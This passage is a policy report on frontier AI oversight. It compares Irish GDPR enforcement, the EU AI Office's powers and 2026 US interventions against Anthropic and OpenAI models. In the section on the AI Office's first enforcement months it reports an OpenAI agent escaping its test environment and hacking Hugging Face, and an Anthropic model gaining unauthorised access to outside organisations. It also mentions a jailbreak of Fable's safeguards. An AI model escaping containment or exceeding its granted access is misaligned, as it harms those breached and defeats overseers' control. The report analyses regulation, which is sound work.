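Between November 2020 and August 2023 the Board ruled on eight of the DPC's draft decisions and required changes to each. In four of these cases the final fine was much higher than the DPC had proposed.

| Case | Who objected | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | 8 regulators | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, January 2023 | Regulators from 10 countries | At most €36 million | €210 million |
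| Instagram advertising, January 2023 | Regulators from 10 countries | At most €23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook data transfers, May 2023 | 4 regulators | None | €1.2 billion |

The highest fines the DPC proposed in each case add up to €109 million, while the final fines add up to €1.815 billion. Even without the last case, the total rose more than fivefold.

The WhatsApp case concerned how clearly the company explained its use of people's data. The Data Protection Commission (2022) acknowledged that the Board had given it a "clear instruction" to reassess and increase the fine it had proposed. Hunton Privacy Blog (2021) reported the range of fines in the original draft.

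In the advertising cases, the regulators also disagreed about whether Meta had broken the law. The Irish drafts did not find it unlawful for Meta to use its contract with users to justify targeted advertising. The Board ruled that such advertising was not a core part of the service, so the contract couldn't justify it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), Ireland had to find an additional breach and fine Meta for it, and to raise the fines for poor transparency. The higher totals therefore partly reflect the additional breach, not only differences in how severely regulators would punish the same offence. Still, the objections corrected an error similar to the one an AI regulator would make if it wrongly judged a training run to be lawful.

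In the last case, Facebook had sent Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection against American surveillance. The DPC wanted to order Meta to suspend the transfers, but thought that also fining it would be disproportionate. The Board disagreed and told the DPC to start its calculation of the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the European Data Protection Board's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023).

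Higher fines aren't necessarily better. Regulators in countries without Meta's European headquarters had less to lose if the company moved jobs elsewhere, and they may have been too harsh. The Board hears only the cases that regulators couldn't settle among themselves, so its eight rulings don't show that Irish decisions are usually wrong. Still, the other regulators' severity alone can't easily explain such large and consistent increases. A home regulator's reasons for leniency, such as concern for the local economy, probably explain part of the difference.

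The procedure also leaves a useful record. In its final Facebook decision, the Data Protection Commission (2023) stated that the Board had directed changes to its draft, and attached the Board's ruling. If AI regulators had to publish drafts and objections in the same way, after removing dangerous technical details, outsiders could learn over time which regulators tend to be lenient.

### Two years before anyone could object

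The WhatsApp case took about 33 months. The DPC opened its investigation in December 2018 and sent out its draft decision in December 2020. It referred the dispute to the Board more than five months later, and the Board ruled in 55 days.

The data transfer case followed nearly the same timetable. According to the European Data Protection Board (2023), the DPC began its investigation in August 2020 and produced its draft in July 2022, although the original complaint dated from 2013. The DPC did not cause all of this delay, since a court challenge by Facebook halted the investigation for several months.

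Other cases have been slower. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data after an investigation that began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). In 2018 someone asked Meta for information it held in internal databases, and complained when Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft only in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court in December. After seven years, the other regulators still had no draft decision they could take to the Board.

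In one open investigation, begun in April 2025, the DPC is examining whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A developer could have finished two 116-day training runs in that time.

The other regulators also depend on the evidence in the lead regulator's file. While the DPC was investigating TikTok's data transfers to China, the company said that its staff there could view European users' data remotely but that no data was stored on Chinese servers. The DPC circulated a draft decision on that basis. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that some data had been on servers in China. With the other regulators' agreement, the DPC closed the case by fining TikTok €530 million for the remote access. It opened a second investigation into the storage.

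### Ireland's side

The DPC can point out that it imposes some of the largest privacy fines in Europe. Its fines came to €4.04 billion between May 2018 and the end of 2025. In 2025 it imposed €530.8 million, almost half of the €1.15 billion imposed by all national regulators together, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because other regulators' objections led to much of the total. In the four cases above, the final fines exceeded the DPC's highest proposals by €1.7 billion, about 42% of all the fines it had imposed by the end of 2025. But the TikTok fine is better evidence for Ireland, because the DPC reached that decision without a dispute before the Board. This suggests the DPC may have learned what its peers would accept.

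The DPC also has a heavy workload. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. It attributes part of the extra work to complainants' use of AI, which has made their documents longer and more complicated. It also received 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators. It had 295 staff at the end of the year. The DPC doesn't keep the fines it imposes, and its annual budget was €29.12 million, slightly more than 5% of its fine on TikTok.

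Ireland's Data Protection Commission has such a heavy workload that it finishes few large investigations. It concluded four in 2025, three of them into Irish public bodies. An AI treaty that made one country the lead regulator for most frontier developers would need to include funding for the extra examiners. Otherwise, that country's taxpayers would fund work that mainly protected people elsewhere.

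The DPC also has to prepare for appeals. It can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, or while an appeal is pending (Data Protection Commission, *Decisions*). By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

Irish courts are still working out the basic rules for these appeals. LinkedIn has challenged a €310 million fine from 2024, and the High Court must first decide how closely judges should review the DPC's decisions and whether a company can introduce new evidence. It heard three days of argument on such questions in December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect. This uncertainty gives a regulator good reason to check every step of its work.

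A final decision may not stop the company's conduct either. The DPC ordered TikTok to make its data transfers to China lawful within six months or suspend them. TikTok argued that obeying would cost billions of dollars and require relocating thousands of staff. In November 2025 the High Court put the orders on hold until it could hear the appeal, and the Supreme Court later agreed to review that decision. If a court did the same with an order to stop a training run, the developer could finish the model before the court heard the appeal.

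### Can the Board order more investigation?

When the Board ruled on Meta's advertising in December 2022, it also found that the DPC hadn't examined the use of sensitive data, such as data about health and religion, even though the complaints had raised it. The Board therefore couldn't decide whether Meta had broken the rules on such data. It told the DPC to investigate and produce a new draft decision, and gave a similar instruction about WhatsApp.

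The DPC sued the Board. It accepted that the Board could correct the conclusions in a draft, but argued that the Board could not order work on other issues. The General Court, the lower court of the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected this argument in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* on 29 January 2025. It held that an objection can concern the scope of an investigation, so the Board can order a wider one if the original analysis was incomplete. The DPC had also warned that this would undermine the one-stop-shop. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the judges replied that the GDPR's main aim is to protect people's data, and that simpler procedures don't take priority over that aim.

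Without the ruling, a lead regulator could have avoided an awkward finding by not investigating the issue. But the Board can order a new investigation only once it has a draft decision, and the regulator that left out the issue still carries out that investigation. In this case, the complaints dated from 2018, and almost 26 months passed between the Board's instruction and the judgment.

A second ruling gave companies a new way to challenge the Board. WhatsApp had asked the EU courts to annul the Board's 2021 decision, but the General Court refused to consider the case because it thought WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed the General Court, holding in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly because the decision bound the DPC and left it no discretion.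 The case went back to the General Court, which must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the rules, more than seven years after the investigation began.

This is consistent with the rule from the Berlusconi banking case, under which the court that reviews a decision depends on which body actually made it. The arrangement is fair to the company, but the company may now have to fight the Board in Luxembourg and the DPC in Dublin over the same fine. An AI treaty could send both disputes to one court with a short deadline.

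### New deadlines from April 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border cases. Under the text the European Parliament (2025) approved, a lead regulator will normally have 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more months in the most complex cases. A simpler cooperation procedure has a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules for handling complaints and hearing the people involved.

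The new regulation on cross-border GDPR enforcement entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only to investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The investigation into Grok's training therefore remains under the old rules.

The new limits should prevent the worst delays, such as the six years in the Google case. They would have made less difference to the WhatsApp and data transfer cases, where the DPC produced its drafts in about two years, within the 27 months allowed for complex cases. For AI, even the normal 15 months would be far too long, since a developer could complete nearly four 116-day training runs in that time.

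### A lead regulator for AI licences

A slow investigation under the GDPR usually helps the company, which can carry on until the regulator decides. Under a licensing system the developer has to wait for approval, so a regulator that favoured its national champion would be more likely to rush out a weak draft decision than to stall.

Suppose State A is the lead regulator for the 10^27 FLOP training run and sends a draft licence to States B and C. C finds the ambiguous test results unconvincing and objects. Under the GDPR's timetable, C would have four weeks to object, the Board could take about two and a half months, and A would have one more month to issue the final decision. The total would be about 133 days, even if A referred the dispute immediately. The developer would wait longer than the run takes, but it couldn't train a dangerous model in the meantime, and A alone couldn't block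 the Board's decision.

If A had run only the easiest tests, C could object to that too, and the Board could order more. It would be better for another country's testing institute to run them, since A's regulator might run the extra tests as half-heartedly as the first ones. The institute would need access to the developer's smaller models and earlier test results, so the treaty should require the developer to provide them to every regulator involved in the case.

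Peer correction is much less effective once the run has started. Suppose a checkpoint shows a dangerous ability on day 40 and A's regulator neither suspends the licence nor issues a draft decision. Under a rule like Article 66, C could ban the model on its own territory for three months, but the training would continue in B. B could shut down the machines if it was willing to lose the income. Otherwise, C would have to ask the Board for an urgent decision. If C asked at once and the Board met its two-week deadline, the decision might come on day 54, but A would still have to carry it out.

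The treaty could avoid relying on A by requiring checkpoint results to go to all the regulators at once and making the licence expire at each checkpoint. A would then have to issue a new draft before training could continue, and the others could object to it. A four-week objection period at every checkpoint would be very expensive for the developer, so the regulators would need to agree on most of the tests and pass marks before the run began.

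## Can central and national AI regulators work side by side? The EU AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission alone supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise most of the AI systems built on those models, meaning finished products such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. If the EU had copied the lead-regulator rule from its data protection system, Ireland would probably have been in charge of several American developers.

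The EU's arrangement is the only one in operation that splits AI supervision between a central and a national level. Supervision begins after notification, and a developer does not need a licence or any other permission to train or release a model.

### From notice to recall

Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the Commission to use this power but can't use it themselves. The EU assigned this task to the Commission in advance, as subsidiarity allows.

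The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test, or after it learns that the model will. A developer planning a 10^27 FLOP run would know this before the run started. At 10^20 operations a second, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

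A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)). The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel (the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*), so an alert needs 31 votes when the panel is full. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it would find one backed by so many experts awkward to ignore.

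The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so under Article 92. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission strong powers of access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the examiners do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with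 the developer during at least the previous 12 months.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

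In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But it can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. The emergency power might therefore not cover a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

### Why this isn't a licence

The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on that market. A company that used its best model only for internal research and never sold it in Europe would probably be outside the Commission's authority.

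Developers also do most of the testing. CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require an independent evaluation of every powerful model, although it covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

Suppose State A is outside the EU and State C is a member. The developer in A notifies the AI Office of its 10^27 FLOP run and starts training. The Office can ask about the ambiguous test results, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its verdict. The results are a weak basis for emergency measures, because they don't show that the developer has broken a rule. The Office could keep the finished model out of C, but by then the training would be over.

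The law does require some high-risk AI systems to pass an independent assessment before they go on sale. If the system falls under the AI Office, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must delegate the work to approved testing organisations, which the applicant pays. This is close to a product licence, but it covers a particular system, not the training of the underlying model.

### Who supervises a company's own chatbot?

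Supervising models and systems separately works well when different companies make them. If a French start-up builds a recruitment tool on an American model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. But many developers build products on their own models. If two regulators shared such a case, the company could tell one that the fault was in the model and the other that it was in the product.

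The original Article 75 gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the model it runs on (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The article didn't say this power was exclusive, so a national authority could also claim the case.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would give it sole authority over these systems and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), grants both. It also treats companies in the same corporate group as one, so a developer can't change regulators by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary.

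The law leaves several kinds of AI system with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model it is built on. These are systems used in regulated products such as machinery, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

| Case | Supervises the model | Supervises the system or its user |
|---|---|---|
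| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A start-up's recruitment tool, built on another company's model | AI Office | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| A developer's safety system for a power grid, built on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
| An employer using a developer's chatbot to assess staff | AI Office | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employer |

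The AI Office's exclusive power prevents contradictory orders, but it also stops a national authority from stepping in if the Office neglects a case. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and has up to four months to explain whether it will act, which is long enough for a developer to finish a 116-day training run. The process is faster when a national authority can't get information about the model behind a high-risk system, because the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

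The two levels also need each other for inspections. AI Office officials investigating a system can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The articles on models contain no similar right of entry, and most of the leading developers' laboratories are outside the EU anyway.

National authorities don't have full control over their own cases. If an authority finds a system breaking the rules and the company doesn't fix the problem, the authority can restrict the system at home. If neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable measures. If anyone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notice. This is roughly the reverse of mutual recognition,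 because countries accept each other's restrictions instead of approvals. The procedure would suit AI treaties well, since one careful receiving state could protect the rest, but the deadlines would have to be much shorter.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for model developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute.

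During the first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with developers, most of which had signed a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when they aren't enough. This is a sensible way to learn from companies that know more than the regulator, but it can also lead the regulator to hold back from enforcing the rules when it should.

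The Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it evidence that doesn't come from the developer's management.

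The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies but said the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

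The Office's dealings with American developers became more public in the autumn. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asked about the OpenAI case on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

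In October it emerged that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about these incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One obvious difficulty is that the Act excludes research done before a model reaches the market.

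Requesting information is the mildest of the Office's formal powers. Its requests show that it will challenge American companies in writing, but they are little evidence that it would keep a popular American model off the market.

The AI Office may be limited more by its staff numbers than by its legal powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a letter. If a thorough examination took six people three months, the whole unit could complete 24 a year, with no time for other work. A recital in the Digital Omnibus urges the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts, but a recital doesn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

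National governments have been slower. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025. The Digital Omnibus attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to delays in setting up national supervision, though it doesn't give the number of countries that were late. A company may therefore face an active regulator for its model while the regulator for a product built on it is still being set up.

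### Does it show that central supervision can work?

The AI Office is good evidence that several governments can give one regulator legal power over the most advanced models. Twenty-seven countries agreed to this in 2024, and in 2026 they gave the central regulator exclusive authority over some products. They also agreed that a shared institution could demand model weights, which many people expect to be the hardest point in any AI treaty. Central supervision was ready sooner than many national authorities, probably because recruiting a few dozen specialists once is easier than doing it 27 times.

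But most EU countries had no frontier developer to protect, and none of them could easily have supervised OpenAI alone. They gave up little by handing supervision to Brussels, and they gained influence over companies they couldn't otherwise control. The United States would give up far more by letting an international body supervise those companies.

The 2023 negotiations support this objection. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the usual name for general-purpose models at the time, and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had campaigned against strict rules. After negotiators agreed on binding rules in December, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced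 or invented.

These governments gave way, so having a national champion doesn't make agreement impossible. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were much smaller than the leading American developers, so the governments had fairly little to lose by giving way. The three governments also objected mainly to the rules, and less to the Commission enforcing them.

Under the Digital Omnibus, governments let the AI Office supervise chatbots but kept control over AI used in policing, border control, courts and power grids. The AI Act also leaves their national security powers untouched. Leading AI states treat frontier models as a national security matter, so they would probably demand a similar exception in any treaty, and that exception could cover nearly everything the treaty was meant to supervise.

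American developers have their own reason to distrust the arrangement. Virkkunen's full title makes her responsible for Europe's "technological sovereignty", which includes reducing its dependence on foreign technology, and the AI Office answers to the same Commission that negotiates trade with the United States. If the Office recalled an American model for good safety reasons, the US government could still call the recall protectionist. A treaty body should keep its examiners separate from officials who promote any member's industry, just as nuclear regulators are supposed to be separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power.

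The EU's experience is more directly useful to other receiving states. A developer might accept losing customers in one small country but would be much more reluctant to lose the EU's market of about 450 million people. Countries without frontier developers could pool their experts and market access in the same way, and they wouldn't need the home state's consent to start.

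## How home governments and dependent countries behaved in 2026

Evidence from banking and data protection suggests that home regulators are often too lenient with their own companies. But in 2026 the government of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, was at times surprisingly strict with them. It forced two American models offline, delayed the general release of a third, and asked developers to keep new models from British testers. It explained little of this publicly, and the countries that depended on the models had no say.

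### An order that promised no licences

In April Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced cyber abilities, which raised fears about what hackers could do with it. The White House prepared an executive order on testing such models, abruptly postponed it in late May, and signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

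Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), offers developers a voluntary government review and doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Officials may help a developer choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early, so they can influence who uses it without refusing a release. Nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so its clause about licensing gives developers little protection. The order doesn't mention foreign regulators.

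### Two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The US government therefore had a chance to object before the release.

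The US government objected three days after Anthropic launched two models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the objection to Amazon researchers who reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

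The evidence seems to have been thin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same software flaws and all could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If Anthropic was right, the order took a product away from a very large number of people and removed hardly any danger.

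The legal basis was doubtful too. Export law restricts sending technology to foreigners, but a foreigner who uses Fable sends requests to a model that stays on its servers. Rasser considers it unsettled whether the law covers such use. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. A licensing office might well have set similar conditions, but it would have done so before the launch and for every developer. The government negotiated these with one company after shutting down its product. Transformer's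 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

The government's motive is unclear. Anthropic had earlier asked the Pentagon to accept restrictions on the use of its models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rasser thinks that an outsider could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his case for a proper review agency doesn't depend on it. He also sees the episode as a kind of capture, because the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another. People usually worry that a captured regulator will be too kind to a company, but it can also be too harsh on that company's competitor. (Amazon isn't simply a competitor here, since its cloud service also sells access to Anthropic's models.)

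### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to stagger the release, and it started with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the launch at the government's request. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the company objected to this becoming the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from "global partners", among others.

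The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval (*Scoop*, 2026), and the general release followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account: "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Before the general release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary scheme as involuntary preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics.

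The delay was 13 days, which is quick for any licensing office. Judging by this case alone, the examination looks fairly good, since government testers had access to the model and to the people who built it. But outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were or what result would have led to a refusal.

The administration also began deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter.

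### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the testing framework in early August and discussed it with AI executives, but didn't publish it. Public information about it comes mostly from people who spoke to journalists. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework calls for developers to submit closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. That probably covers the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Executives said it would be risky to skip the voluntary review, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

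The framework's exemption for American models whose weights anyone can download is the clearest example of leniency in the American record. Review before release matters more for these models than for closed ones because their release cannot be undone. The exemption may do little harm while open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but in that case it should end once they reach a certain capability, and there is no public sign that it does.

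Some secrecy about the government's cyber benchmark is justified, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn what the government fears most. Those risks don't justify hiding which developers must submit their models, who decides, or how a company can challenge a decision. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such favoritism if the rules were unpublished.

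Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't even know who had access to it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

The White House was more open about its agreements with companies. In October it published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some leading developers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

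### Britain loses its early access, then gets it back

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes one reason: "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports the other, that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

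The second reason has some merit. If a model can find flaws in government computers, officials will want to fix those flaws before many more people can use it. But giving access to a few dozen testers at an allied government's institute adds little to the risk that someone will exploit the flaws first. The testers may also find a problem that the Americans have missed.

The order of testing matters because time is short. If American agencies take the full 30 days and the developer launches its model on day 31, the British testers will not see it before the public does. To test it before launch, they would need either their own period after the American one or permission to work at the same time.

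Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies raised no objection and that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Britain's access therefore depended on the goodwill of both the companies and their home government.

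On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share models with Britain before release. The administration didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change of policy. The reversal restored Britain's early access but didn't make it a right. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model by law, although that law mainly covers models on the EU market.

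### Strict on whose behalf?

These cases don't show that the fear of rubber-stamping was wrong. There were only a few, all under one administration, and they all concerned abilities that could threaten American computer systems. A government can examine that danger carefully and still neglect risks that fall mainly on other countries. The administration also intervened only when a model was about to be released or already had been, and there is no public record of it delaying a training run.

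The June order was harsh on Anthropic, but it treated foreigners as the danger. American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. If State A let its developer complete the 10^27 FLOP run and then behaved the same way, it would bar people in State C from the finished model while its own companies used it to find and fix their software flaws. State C would still be at risk if someone stole the model, but it couldn't use the model to defend itself.

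If an international body could override only approvals, as the lenient-regulator problem suggests, it could do nothing for C here. Letting it override refusals too would help only if it could order A's company to supply its product abroad, which governments would be very unlikely to accept. A more realistic treaty could require a home state that withdraws a model to give other members its technical reasons, and to give them some notice unless the danger is immediate. It could also protect other members' right to test.

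### What the Dutch government told parliament

Dutch members of parliament sent the cabinet 23 questions about the June shutdown and related matters. On 31 August Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, confirmed that Dutch and European users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no European say and no way to appeal. The cabinet had not known about the decision in advance.

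Aerdts acknowledged that Europe had no model comparable to Fable or Mythos. The cabinet expected little economic damage this time, because the controls had ended and businesses could use other good models. But it warned that companies without access to the most advanced models might eventually be less able to find and fix their own security flaws. It also advised caution about relying on a non-European model for that work.

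The cabinet's remedies were modest. A cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August requires government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to make their own plans for the loss of a model. The cabinet had expressed interest, with reservations, in a Franco-German project to build frontier AI, but it still wanted the market to pay for Europe's largest AI data centres. Asked about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers worldwide depend on, the cabinet replied that it was working on competitiveness in general. It refused to discuss publicly how it was preparing for a cut-off.

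Dutch officials were also studying whether to set up an independent safety institute like Britain's. An institute could give the Netherlands its own assessment of a model's risks, but it wouldn't have kept Fable online. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable, and British users still lost access at the same time as Dutch users.

### Twenty-one countries ask for more

Three weeks later, on 22 September, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists their main requests:

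- Developers should have to test models before release and let qualified outside experts examine them.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should consider creating an international body to set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

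The request is fairly cautious. Governments would only have to consider creating the body, which would write standards and monitor compliance. The statement, as reported, doesn't propose that it grant or refuse licences.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign the statement, so it has the support of many receiving states but of neither leading AI power. The signatories could still apply the first two requests in their own markets, and a developer would find it harder to ignore 21 countries with the same testing rule than one.

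### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain prefers to start with an agreement that the leading AI states might join. On the day of the 21-country statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York for his first meeting with President Trump since taking office. He had told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and that it would seek a global AI agreement while it led the G20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Good relations with the United States did not prevent the American request to withhold models from British testers, which became public three days after the statement.

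On 30 November Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and outlined what it would cover. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

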